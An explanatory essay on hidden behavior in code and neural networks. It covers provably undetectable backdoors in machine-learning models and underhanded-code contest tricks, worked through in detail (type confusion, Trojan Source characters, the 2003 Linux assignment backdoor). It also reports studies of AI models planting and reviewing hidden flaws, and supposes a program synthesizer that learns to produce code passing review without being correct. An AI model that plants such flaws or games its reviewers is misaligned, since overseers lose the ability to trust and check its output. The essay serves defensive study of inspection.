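# Hidden malicious behavior in readable code and undetectable backdoors in neural networks

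## Source code, compiled programs and network weights as things to inspect

Computer programs and neural networks can both contain behavior that their makers have deliberately hidden from the people who rely on them. In a program, this behavior may be in source code that looks correct, or it may be introduced by the tools that compile the code into something a machine can run. In a neural network, it is in the weights, the long list of numbers that determines what the network computes. Programmers have worried about hidden behavior in software for decades, but the theory for networks is more recent. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave precise definitions and proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Both problems are relevant to a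 proposal to build advanced AI from programs that people can read instead of from trained weights.

### One loan rule as code and as weights

Source code is the text that programmers write and other programmers read. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone who earns less than $20,000 a year, and lends everyone else up to three times their income minus their existing debt. In a simplified programming language the rule takes five lines:

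```
approve(income, debt, amount):
    if income < 20000:
        return no
    limit = 3 * income - debt
    return yes if amount <= limit, otherwise no
```

Someone who has never programmed can follow most of this, but a processor cannot run it. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The result, called the compiled program, is a string of bytes that tell the processor to move numbers, compare them and jump from one instruction to another. The compiler usually discards names such as "limit". Reviewers mostly read source code, while users mostly run compiled programs, so a review protects users only if the compiler translated the code faithfully.

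A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes on the result; in a common design it passes on zero whenever the result is negative. Two such units and an output are enough for the loan rule:

- A = max(0, 20,000 − income)
- B = max(0, amount + debt − 3 × income)
- output = −(A + B), and the bank approves if the output is zero

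For an applicant who earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and asks for $150,000, A is zero, B is 10,000 and the output is −10,000, so the bank refuses. The five lines of code also refuse, because the limit is $140,000. The two versions agree on every possible application. Without its labels, though, the network is a list of eleven numbers: −1, 0, 0, 20,000, −3, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0.

Engineers rarely set weights by hand. They start from random numbers and let a training algorithm adjust them until the network makes few errors on examples such as the bank's past decisions. The trained network might use several dozen units to approximate the rule, with weights like 0.8137 and −2.0561, and neither the 3 nor the 20,000 among them.

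Language models can now write network weights directly, which makes the comparison between code and weights less hypothetical. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn plain-language descriptions into small networks without training. Its network for a 2024 income tax schedule has 161 weights, and they proved that it stays within $1.90 of the true tax for every income up to $2 million. Well above that range, it fails without warning. They concede that a program is simpler for a stand-alone rule.

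Understanding a network's weights is harder than recording them, but it is no longer hopeless. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing or writing the weights of other networks. On the reading tasks, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. When the task was to repair a language model, no model came close to the quality of a fix made by training.

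In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers of about 125,000 weights as plain text, without the numerical tools that Marasini and colleagues had allowed, and asked what the classifiers did. The model got local arithmetic right, and worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps. It was much worse at telling what the networks had learned to recognize. It mistook networks trained on pictures of fast food for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs of vehicles and animals. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a real CIFAR-10 network, the model still separated the vehicles from the animals but misidentified every pair of classes it went on to interpret. He tested one model, mostly in single runs, so the result shows how such readings can fail but not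 how often. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody reads those the way a loan officer could read the five lines.

### Planted behavior, honest bugs and adversarial examples

Planted behavior is behavior that the maker of a program or network builds in and hides from its users. The trigger is the input or condition that sets it off. For example, a sixth line in the loan program could approve any request whose amount ends in 4271. Anyone who read the code would see that line at once.

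A bank that only ran tests might well miss the trigger. If the last four digits were evenly spread, one application in 10,000 would contain it, and a test on 1,000 random applications would miss it about 90 percent of the time. Real applicants prefer round sums, so a test on their applications would be even more likely to miss it. Even a test that included the trigger would reveal its effect only if the rule would otherwise have refused that loan.

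Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar case. A bank hires an outside company, which they name Snoogle, to train its loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out data and finds it accurate. Snoogle sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank's classifier approves them. Accuracy tests do not expose this because they measure performance on typical inputs, and the altered profiles are extremely rare among those.

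An honest bug can do as much damage as a deliberate flaw, but nobody intended or hid it. One of the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined was meant to give the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. The language model that wrote it put a 4 where a 5 belonged, so every date came out one day wrong. A single test exposes an error like that, but a hostile maker can choose a trigger to avoid the tests. A bug differs from a deliberate flaw in how it got there, and an inspector may have no record of that. If the last line of the loan rule had "<" in place of "<=", the text would be the same whether the mistake was a slip or a favor to someone.

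Adversarial examples are a third thing. They are inputs with small changes that make a trained network give a wrong answer, and they turn up in ordinary networks whose makers planted nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues separate them from backdoors on four grounds:

- A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor even if the honest training method guarantees a network free of adversarial examples, and the result will look like that method's normal product.
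- Anyone may find and exploit a natural adversarial example. A backdoor requires a secret, the backdoor key, which lets its holder set it off on inputs of their choice.
- The backdoor can come in through the random numbers used in training, so proof that the trainer followed the prescribed steps does not exclude it.
- The change to the input can be far smaller. For an input made of *d* numbers, a natural adversarial example takes a change of roughly √*d*, while their backdoor needs about *d*^ε for some small ε. With *d* at 10,000 and ε at 0.1, and leaving constant factors aside, that is 100 against 2.5.

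### The maker, the inspector and the user

Every case involves three roles. The maker produces the program or network. The inspector examines it and accepts or rejects it. The user depends on it and bears the loss if the inspector was wrong. One party can fill two roles, as the bank does when it both inspects and uses Snoogle's classifier.

The maker may be a hostile person or company, but hidden behavior can also arise without hostility. A synthesizer is any automatic system that produces programs, by search or with a language model. Suppose its developers reward it each time reviewers accept its output. A program that only looks right then earns the same reward as one that is right, so behavior that reviewers miss can survive the selection even though no human asked for it. "Planted" is a loose description of such behavior, since there may be no intention behind the concealment, but the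 inspector faces much the same problem.

Inspection depends heavily on whether the inspector has the source code, the compiled program, the full list of weights, or only the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. In every case, the inspector has limited time and computing power and must rule out every possible trigger, even though the maker needs only one. A loan rule with just three inputs (income, debt and loan amount) has 10^18 possible applications if each input can take a million whole-dollar values. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 30 years.

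### Efficient tests, one-way functions and digital signatures

When theorists ask whether a test can find a backdoor, they therefore mean an *efficient* test, not an exhaustive one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, where *n* is the size of what it examines. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. For *n* = 128, *n*³ is about two million steps, which a laptop finishes instantly, while 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38, beyond any computer. The test may use random choices and any shortcut that the object's structure allows, so if no efficient test exists, all such shortcuts fail too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a shortcut of this kind to certify a checksum network on all 10^16 possible card numbers in a tenth of a second, because they only had to follow 145 internal states.

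The definition concerns how computation grows with size, and it can be misleading for a system of a given size. In November 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, published a quantum algorithm for problems about certain structured lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie several new encryption standards. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Yet the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, at the sizes now in use, the algorithm would need vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical.

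A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplication is the usual candidate. A computer can multiply two large primes in microseconds, but no one has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Formally, a function *f* is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute *f*(*x*) from *x*, but no efficient algorithm given *f*(*x*) for a random *x* has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is a major open question in computer science. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist because good candidates have withstood long efforts to break them.

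A digital signature works like a seal that only one person can apply but anyone can check. The signer generates two matching keys, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature for any message, and anyone can use the verification key to confirm that the signature fits the message. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even given signatures on many other messages of the attacker's choice. Cryptographers know how to build signatures from any one-way function. Signatures matter for hidden behavior because a program can contain the complete check in plain view, and a person who reads every line still cannot produce an input that passes.

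All of this depends on assumptions about particular mathematical problems, and some of those assumptions have recently failed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography now used on the internet, though not in the newer US standards meant to resist quantum computers. Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) had argued in September that public-key encryption as a whole depends on shaky assumptions.

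In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) denies that the foundations of cryptography are crumbling. She argues that confidence comes from surviving scrutiny, which AI increases. She also notes that the new lattice results do not weaken systems built on unstructured lattices. Secure signatures need only some one-way function, a weaker assumption than any known to suffice for public-key encryption, so breaking one scheme, or even all public-key encryption, would not by itself show that secure signatures are impossible.

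### The proposal to build AI from programs

The contrast between five readable lines and eleven bare numbers suggests building advanced AI systems from synthesized programs instead of trained weights, so that people could read what the systems do. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the best-known case for replacing networks with code. They argued that neural networks are good at learning, but that once training has discovered an algorithm, ordinary software can carry it out just as well. Their guarantee would come from machine-checked proofs about that software, so it would not depend on a human reader. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, makes the claim about readability more directly, describing learned models in the form of programs as "by definition, more transparent" than black-box networks.

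The loan rule is easy to check partly because it is short and partly because whoever wrote it had nothing to hide. A program that did the work of a modern AI system would probably be enormous, and it would come from a synthesizer whose output humans had been accepting or rejecting all along. Is planted behavior still easier to find in source code than in weights if the maker wants to deceive the inspector, or if optimization has favored whatever inspectors let through?

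## How source code can read as correct and do something else

Since 2004, programmers have competed to deceive people who read their source code. The published entries are the best collection of underhanded code, which its author writes to look clear and correct while doing something else. Good underhanded code is harder to deal with than obfuscated code, which reviewers can usually see is hard to understand and can reject for that reason alone.

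### Contests in deceiving a reviewer

Despite its name, the Obfuscated V Contest asked for underhanded code. Horn (2004) announced it in *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest* a few weeks before that year's US presidential election, citing scandals over electronic voting. According to the rules in *The Obfuscated V contest*, each program had to count the votes in a string of letters (K for Kerry, B for Bush and N for Nader) and print the totals. It could cheat for one candidate all the time or only on election day. The judges ran the date-triggered programs on November 1, when the programs had to count correctly, and read the code on November 2.

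Scott Craver, an electrical engineer at Binghamton University, entered Horn's contest and then founded the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. Each round set a small, dull task in the programming language C, such as routing luggage or blacking out part of an image. The scoring rules in the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2015 Challenge* (2015) favored short, readable programs and valued a flaw based on a misread letter as highly as an intricate technical one. A flaw earned more points if its author could plausibly pass it off as an innocent error once someone found it, and if it still looked innocent with syntax coloring, which editors use to distinguish comments, numbers and keywords.

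The deniability rule matters outside the contest too, because an inspector who finds such a flaw has no proof that anyone planted it, as with the misplaced "<" in the loan rule.

Other contests followed, and Wheeler (2020) surveyed them in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. A JavaScript contest in 2015 drew 34 valid entries, some of which exploited the reviewer's habits more than the language. Several entrants put a comment above their malicious code with a link to StackOverflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The organizer admitted he found it easier to skip code with a good comment above it.

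### A warhead detector that reads numbers at the wrong size

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest imagined two countries disarming under a treaty. An inspector scans a warhead and obtains a gamma-ray spectrum, a list of counts, one for each energy band. Plutonium produces a known pattern of peaks, but the full spectrum would also reveal secrets of the weapon's design, so a program compares it with a trusted reference and outputs only yes or no. Contestants had to write the comparison so that the host country could get a yes for a fake.

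The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote 66 lines of code in three files and documents them in *2015 intro* as if for an honest product. The program first adds up the counts and rejects any warhead whose total is too low. It then smooths both spectra and takes differences between neighboring bands, which leaves a "fingerprint" of the peaks. Finally, it treats each fingerprint as an arrow in many-dimensional space and computes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. A cosine of 1 means that the peaks agree in position and relative height. The program answers yes if the cosine reaches a threshold. Åkesson recommended 0.6 after trying 1,000 pairs of matching spectra and 1,000 pairs of different ones. The method comes from published work on mass spectrometry, and a reviewer who checks the formulas will find them correct.

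The flaw is a missing line in the file that computes the cosine. C programmers put definitions that several files share in a header file, which each of those files must include. Åkesson's header defines a number type called `float_t` as an 8-byte "double". His main file includes this header, but the cosine file includes only the standard mathematics header, which on most modern systems defines `float_t` as a 4-byte "float". So the main file stores 8-byte numbers, and the cosine function reads the same memory as 4-byte numbers.

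One result is that the function never reads the upper half of the spectrum. A thousand bands fill 8,000 bytes, but the function reads a thousand 4-byte numbers, so it stops after 4,000.

It also garbles the lower 500. Both formats store a number as a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, but a double uses 11 bits for the exponent and a float uses 8. When the program reads the front half of a double as a float, three bits of the exponent end up among the digits, and the effect is close to taking an eighth root. The back half contains only zeros if the original was a whole number of moderate size, so it turns into a harmless 0. Åkesson chose his smoothing steps to preserve this property. The standard formats give these values:

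| Number stored in 8 bytes | The same bytes read as two 4-byte numbers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5625 and 0 |
| 100 | 3.390625 and 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.4765625 and 0 |

The garbling shrinks a hundredfold difference in height to less than twofold. Suppose the reference fingerprint has the values 1,000 and 10 at two positions in the lower half, a fake has 10 and 1,000 at the same positions, and both are zero elsewhere. The true cosine is 20,000 / 1,000,100, or about 0.02, so the detector should reject the fake. With the garbled values, the cosine is 22.94 / 26.61, or about 0.86, and the detector accepts it.

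The check on total counts still works because it is in the main file. Åkesson explains in *2015 spoilers* that a cheating country would leave a little of the real material in place and add something that radiates strongly in the upper half of the spectrum, which the cosine function does not read. One of his forged spectra passes at any threshold up to 0.72. Many of his randomly generated forgeries failed, but the country could test forgeries in advance and use the best one.

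The error is easy to miss because each file is correct by itself. A C compiler translates files separately, and the linker then joins the results, matching functions by name without comparing their number types. A compiler would reject a file with two conflicting definitions of `float_t`, but neither file contains both. If someone notices the error, Åkesson can say he forgot to include a header, which is a common mistake. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016) notes that once a reader has missed the type confusion, nothing else in the code looks suspicious. Accuracy tests are of little help in finding the error, as was the case with Snoogle's backdoor.

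### Four gaps between the text and what runs

Åkesson's entry exploits a mismatch between modules, the separately written parts of a program. Other tricks depend on a mismatch between the source text and how it is displayed, between the text and the rules of the language, or between the code and the mathematics it implements.

Source code can mislead a reviewer because the text on the screen may not show exactly which characters the compiler processes, or in what order. In many typefaces a lowercase l looks like the digit 1, and Craver's own entry in the 2004 vote contest added a variable named `l` to a total where the reader would see a 1. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson described a much more general method, which they called Trojan Source. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible control characters for mixing right-to-left scripts such as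 Arabic with left-to-right ones. Most compilers accept these characters inside comments and quoted text, but in an editor they can change the order in which the code is displayed, so that live code looks like part of a comment. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that the same trick could lead someone supervising a coding agent to approve a command other than the one displayed.

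*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) also covers invisible characters, backspaces that remove text from view, and look-alike letters from other alphabets. Wheeler's doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), mentions the cruder method of indenting code so far that some editors do not show it. These tricks are probably the easiest to block, because a tool can reformat every file before review and reject any character outside a short approved list. Wheeler's 2020 study recommended both measures, a year before Trojan Source.

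The rules of a programming language can mislead a reader even when the screen displays the code accurately. Sam Blackburn won the 2009 Underhanded C Contest with a luggage program that replaced swear words in clerks' comments with starred versions. His word list lacked one comma, as the contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009) explains. C joins adjacent strings, so "damn" received a nine-character replacement, and the extra characters could overflow into the field that marks a record as deleted. A clerk who typed "damn" could therefore make a bag's routing record disappear. In *Obsessbook*, Åkesson admired a 2013 entry by Gaëtan Leurent that used an operation C leaves undefined. This caused the optimizer, the part of the compiler that speeds programs up, to delete a safety check that was visible in the source.

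The best-known attack of this kind happened outside any contest. On November 5, 2003, programmers found two unauthorized lines in a copy of the source code for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* concludes that someone had apparently broken into the server that held the copy. In simplified form, the lines were:

```
if (options == FORBIDDEN_PAIR and (user_id = 0))
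    return error
```

The code looks like a check that rejects an improper request. But it uses a single equals sign, which in C assigns a value, instead of the two needed to compare values. It therefore sets the calling program's user ID to 0, the number of the "root" account, which gives the program full control of the machine. The assignment also produces the value 0, which C treats as false, so the code reports no error and the program continues.

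Larry McVoy noticed the attack because the change lacked a pointer to a record of its approval in the master copy, which every genuine change carried. Even then, he overlooked the single equals sign. When another programmer on the kernel mailing list explained what the lines did, McVoy (2003) replied, "Good eyes, I missed that." The disguise as a typing error did not last long under scrutiny either, because, as InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) points out, the function had no reason to deal with user IDs at all.

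Mismatches between modules take other forms than Åkesson's. *2014 Winners* (XcottCraver, 2015) describes an entry in which two files start with the same instruction about how tightly to pack records in memory, with a comment citing a repair ticket. A header that only one of the files includes then changes the packing back. The two files therefore use different positions for the same fields, and the program updates the wrong field.

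Finally, a mathematically correct formula can give the wrong result when a computer evaluates it. About a third of the 2015 entries relied on NaN, short for "not a number", which is what a computer returns for 0 divided by 0. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a detector that reports "no" when the score is below the threshold and "yes" otherwise will report "yes" for a score of NaN. Few of these entries reached the judges' short list, partly because C programmers are wary of any division without a check for zero.

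Stephen Dolan's entry in the same year relied on floating-point rounding. It adds up the squared differences between two spectra and then subtracts the largest as an outlier, which seems statistically sensible. But a double keeps only about 16 significant digits. If the first difference is a billion times larger than the others, its square is 10^18 times larger than theirs, so adding their squares to it changes nothing. Subtracting the outlier then leaves exactly zero, which indicates a perfect match. The judges liked the idea but thought the spectrum it required was unrealistic.

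John Meacham won in 2008 with a program that blacks out parts of an image. The image format stores brightness as text, and the program replaces every digit in those parts with a 0. They appear solid black because 0 and 000 are the same number. But the file still reveals whether each original value had one, two or three digits, which is often enough to tell dark pixels from bright ones (*This year's challenge*, 2008).

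### Wheeler's test of five simple checks

Many of these tricks copy mistakes that programmers make anyway, and tools for finding such mistakes already exist. Wheeler examined the programs from the 2004 vote contest to see how well these tools would work against them. Of the 41 published programs, 40 contained an attack, and he found one of five familiar problems in 25 of those. Nine misused macros (C's rules for replacing one piece of text with another), seven confused letters with digits, five accessed memory outside the proper area, two hid code in comments, and two used = in place of ==.

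He then picked five checks. His table of results gives these counts, with some samples caught more than once:

| Check | Samples caught |
|---|---|
| Run the program under AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports improper memory access | 5 |
| Allow macros only where nothing else will do | 9 |
| Forbid names that look like digits | 8 |
| Use syntax coloring and reformat comments so that no code can follow them on a line | 2 |
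| Turn on a long list of warnings in the gcc compiler | 15 |

Together the checks caught 30 of the 40 samples, or 75 percent. They would have caught 31, but gcc's detector for misleading indentation had a bug, which Wheeler reported. He thought 6 of the other 9 would make a human reviewer suspicious because of odd constructions or needless repetition. That left 3 samples, or 7.5 percent, that were neither caught nor suspicious.

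One of those three entries tests twice for a lowercase "n" where it should test for "n" and "N", so Nader's votes go elsewhere. In another, a loop that should initialize a whole array takes its length from a different array and stops too early. The third converts a list of vote counts to the wrong number type, much as Åkesson's program did eleven years later. The contest's organizers scored the three between 3.7 and 5.3 out of 10. The top entries in the two categories scored 7.0 and 7.3, but both triggered gcc warnings, so the code that most impressed human judges was not the hardest for tools to catch.

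Wheeler chose the checks behind the 75 percent figure after he had seen the samples, and he concedes that someone could call this unfair. He aimed only to show that a few general checks can often work. He ran gcc on every sample but mostly judged what the other checks would find, so half of the 30 detections depend largely on his judgment. He also decided alone which samples looked suspicious, and two of the 40 were his own contest entries.

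The contestants were not writing to defeat these five checks. Åkesson's 2013 entry compiles cleanly with a common set of gcc warnings enabled. The 2003 kernel attack probably would not have triggered the warning that flagged both of Wheeler's samples with a single equals sign, because that warning looks for an assignment without extra parentheses, and the attack's line had them.

Wheeler's most telling evidence about human readers was accidental. To find the malicious lines, he used the organizers' short published notes on how each program cheated. Four notes were wrong or misleading, or described an attack that was not in the published code. One gave the cause as a swap of the letter O and the digit 0, when the real cause was an arithmetic operator that sent every vote to one of two candidates. Even with the notes and the knowledge that the code was malicious, Wheeler found some attacks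 hard to locate. He improved with practice, although the samples also became easier as he went down the list. Neither his study nor the contests measured how often reviewers miss such code when they do not know it is there, and measuring that requires controlled tests.

Wheeler is nevertheless optimistic, because an attacker has to write code that looks right while doing one particular wrong thing, and each extra check makes that harder. He argues that the checks need not be perfect if the risk of exposure deters people from trying. Deterrence works on human attackers, but much less on an automatic search that loses nothing when a reviewer rejects a candidate.

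### Changing the language and calling in specialists

The designers of a language can also remove constructions that mislead people. Solidity is a language for programs that hold and transfer money on Ethereum, a blockchain. Many entries in its first underhanded contest, in 2017, redefined a built-in name such as `now` or `msg`, so it no longer did what the reader expected. According to Christian Reitwiessner, a Solidity developer quoted by Wheeler, the team had added compiler warnings about reused names shortly before the contest. The developers learned from the entries that these warnings were incomplete and began extending them. They also found that an automatic logic solver could detect some of the attacks.

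Another common trick exploited the ability to send money to a Solidity program without running the code that is supposed to record the payment, which leaves the program's accounts wrong. Reitwiessner called this difficult to fix in the language itself. Wheeler reports that the developers have since refined both the language and its compiler. They block what they can, warn about the rest, and tell reviewers what to look for, an approach Wheeler regards as a model.

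Such changes do little against the winning entries in the Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018. Many of these entries exploited technical weaknesses in the cryptography itself, so a reader could understand every line and still miss the problem. A reader could miss a trapdoor constant in the same way, because it looks like an arbitrary number but its author chose it so that someone holds a matching secret. Wheeler did not examine the cryptography entries in detail. He concluded that specialists must review such code in depth, and that simple checks can at least save them from having to look for the cruder tricks.

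## How often reviewers find a flaw planted in code

To measure how often reviewers miss a planted flaw, an experimenter has to know where the flaw is and keep that from the reviewers. Wheeler's review of 40 samples does not meet this condition, because he had the organizers' notes beside him as he read. The kind of flaw also matters. Most studies of code review plant copies of common mistakes, but a few plant flaws designed to escape notice.

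### The Pvote review

Ka-Ping Yee wrote Pvote, a program for voting machines, as part of his doctoral research at Berkeley. He kept it to 460 lines in a simple, restricted subset of Python so that others could check it. In 2007, he and the computer scientist David Wagner had expert reviewers examine it. For one part of the review, they planted three bugs in a 100-line section, rated them easy, medium and hard, and told the reviewers to look there.

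According to Yee's dissertation, several reviewers found the easy bug, one found the medium bug and nobody found the hard one. Together they spent about 20 hours, or 12 minutes per marked line. At that pace, one person working full-time would need about a century to review a million-line program.

The reviewers had more help than most inspectors get. Wagner describes the arrangements in a message reprinted in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). The reviewers received an outline of the design principles and a document that argued in detail why Pvote was secure. They could also question Yee and Wagner, who had warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. But to save time, the two promised to answer honestly any factual question the reviewers could have settled themselves, such as how Python behaves or what the code does when it runs.

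Testing would not have caught what the reviewers missed. Before an election, officials often cast a few trial ballots, usually with at least one vote for each candidate, and check the totals. Wagner later published a version of the modified program as a puzzle, and he says he and Yee deliberately chose a bug that this test would not catch.

The reviewers said afterwards that they had grown tired and found it hard to keep distrusting the author, who answered their questions during the review. Most of what he told them was true. More expertise would not obviously have solved either problem.

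The experiment, with three bugs and one small group of experts, is too small to establish a detection rate. It does show that specialists can miss a bug planted in a short program written to be checked, even when they know roughly where to look. It may also understate what a hostile author could do. Wagner points out that he and Yee added the bug as an afterthought to code designed to be secure, whereas someone who meant to deceive from the start could have designed the whole program around the flaw.

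### Developers and ordinary security flaws

Larger studies have used flaws that copy common mistakes. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. Each participant's change contained one of two flaws, both caused by a failure to check what a user had typed in.

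One flaw was an SQL injection, in which the program pastes the user's text straight into a database command, so a user can type part of a command and the database will run it. Textbooks teach this attack, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65 percent) found the flaw. The other flaw let users gain an advantage by entering a negative number where the number should have been positive. Only 14 of 66 reviewers (21 percent) found that one.

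The experimenters then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and offered a second look. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. Eight participants said they had confused the vulnerability with a different bug, which the experimenters had added to check effort.

Someone planting a flaw can choose the kind, and would presumably avoid the one in the textbooks. The 21 percent is therefore the more relevant figure for a hostile maker, although nobody had tried to disguise that flaw either.

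Reviewers also find much less when nobody has asked them to think about security. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 participants a change with two flaws. The program wrote sensitive data into an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break quickly. These were the results for the participants who received no checklist:

| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the data leak | Found the weak password protection |
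|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Review the code for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |

Two more groups received a checklist along with the security instruction and did no better than the group with the instruction alone, even though one of the checklists was short and tailored to the flaws in the code. Braz and colleagues summarize the effect of the instruction as an eightfold increase, which refers to the odds of finding a flaw. The detection rate for both flaws combined rose from 12 percent without the instruction to 54 percent with it, whether or not reviewers also had a checklist.

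These participants were volunteers working online for a $5 donation to charity, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment did not finish it. Reviewers with a stake in the code might do better, though they would usually have far more to read.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a user study with 14 machine-learning practitioners. For each of two neural networks, they compared a clean source file with a backdoored one and chose the version they preferred. They had 15 minutes and were not warned about the backdoors. Each backdoor was in the code that defines how the network computes, not in the weights. It made up 1 to 1.5 percent of the file and matched the style of the surrounding code.

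No participant raised a security concern. Participants chose the backdoored version 18 times out of 28. They gave reasons such as coding style, modularity and what looked like extra features. With so few people, this could be chance, so the study does not show that people prefer backdoored code. But participants did not favor the clean version either, even though the experimenters had already picked out the relevant files and put a clean copy next to each.

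### Language models as reviewers of source code

Language models now review code too, and the best evidence on how well they catch deliberately hidden flaws comes from *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study set AI attackers against AI reviewers on 14 widely used open-source C and C++ libraries. Each attacker received real maintenance work and had to hide a memory error in it, a flaw that makes the program read or write outside its proper area of memory. The attacker also had to supply an input that exploited the error, and the attack counted as valid only if that input crashed the altered code but not the original. Six attacking models produced 1,088 valid attacks.

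Three AI models then reviewed each attack without seeing the exploit. They could run programs and edit the code. Yang and colleagues told them to repair any exploitable memory error and warned them that most changes are safe, then ran the exploit again on the edited code. A reviewer caught the attack if the code still compiled and the exploit no longer crashed it, but undoing the whole change did not count. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the code still did its job, so removing a feature could also count as a catch. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85 percent of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 88 percent and GPT-6-Sol 91 percent.

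The averages conceal a large difference between three kinds of attack. Some attackers had only a description of a task. Others had also seen the project's genuine repair for a bug, and could imitate it. A third group could spread the flaw over a stretch of 50 to 199 real changes, all of which the reviewer then had to read. The percentages below are the attacks that still worked after review:

| Attacker's position | Attacks | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol | Survived all three |
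|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Genuine repair in hand | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| Long series of real changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |

Having more innocent code around a flaw by itself makes the flaw harder to catch. Sonnet 5 caught 90 percent of 143 attacks of the third kind when it saw only the altered changes and those that depended on them, but 80 percent when it saw the full series. This counts against relying on reading to find flaws in a very large synthesized program, where nearly all the code would be innocent.

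Reviewers missed many attacks because they never looked at the planted code. Sonnet 5 never opened or displayed any of the planted lines in 38 percent of the attacks of the third kind that it missed, and GPT-6-Sol did not in 36 percent of those it missed. Reviewers that wrote their own test inputs did better, although a reviewer is more likely to test code it already suspects. Running the project's existing tests did not help. Reviews that missed the attack had run them more often than reviews that caught it, and the tests usually passed.

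Several reviewers together catch more flaws than one, but fewer than their separate rates suggest. All three missed 28 of the 1,088 attacks, compared with about 4 if their misses had been independent within each row of the table, so some flaws are hard for every reviewer. A second reviewer from another company still helps considerably, since GPT-6-Sol caught 69 percent of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed.

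The scoring is strict in counting an attack as missed when the reviewer rejects the change but repairs the wrong lines, since many projects would discard a rejected change. This rule hardly affects the Claude models, which left the code unchanged in about four of five misses, usually approving it. GPT-6-Sol left the code unchanged in only 21 of its misses, or 2 percent of all the attacks. In the other 79 misses, it rejected the change and edited something else.

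A project that dropped every change GPT-6-Sol rejected would therefore have been quite safe, at least against these attacks. But in about nine in ten of those mistaken repairs, GPT-6-Sol's report never mentioned the planted code, so it rejected the change for some other reason. A reviewer that rejected every change would keep out even more attacks. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers reject honest changes, so we don't know how much useful work a project would lose by relying on them.

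The models' 85 to 91 percent is not comparable with the 46 and 61 percent for developers who were looking for security issues. The models had different flaws to find and could run the code, while the developers could only read it. None of these studies gave people and models the same flaws under the same conditions.

The attackers in *CyberDual* also never saw the reviewers' instructions. The experimenters finalized every attack before any review began, so the attackers could not revise one that failed. The catch rates therefore apply to flaws that a capable model hides on its first serious attempt. They could be much lower for flaws selected because the same reviewer had already missed them.

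### Compiled programs and the cost of false alarms

Users often have only the compiled program, where backdoors are harder for models to find. For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors by hand to open-source network programs, compiled them and removed the remaining labels. The models had free tools that turn machine instructions back into rough source code. They had to say whether a backdoor was present and, usually, where it began. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49 percent of the time.

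Grabowski and colleagues did not try hard to disguise the backdoors they planted, and thought a skilled person could spot them relatively easily. Claude Opus 4.5 found one in a web server within five minutes, partly because the function that ran the attacker's commands still had "debug" in its name.

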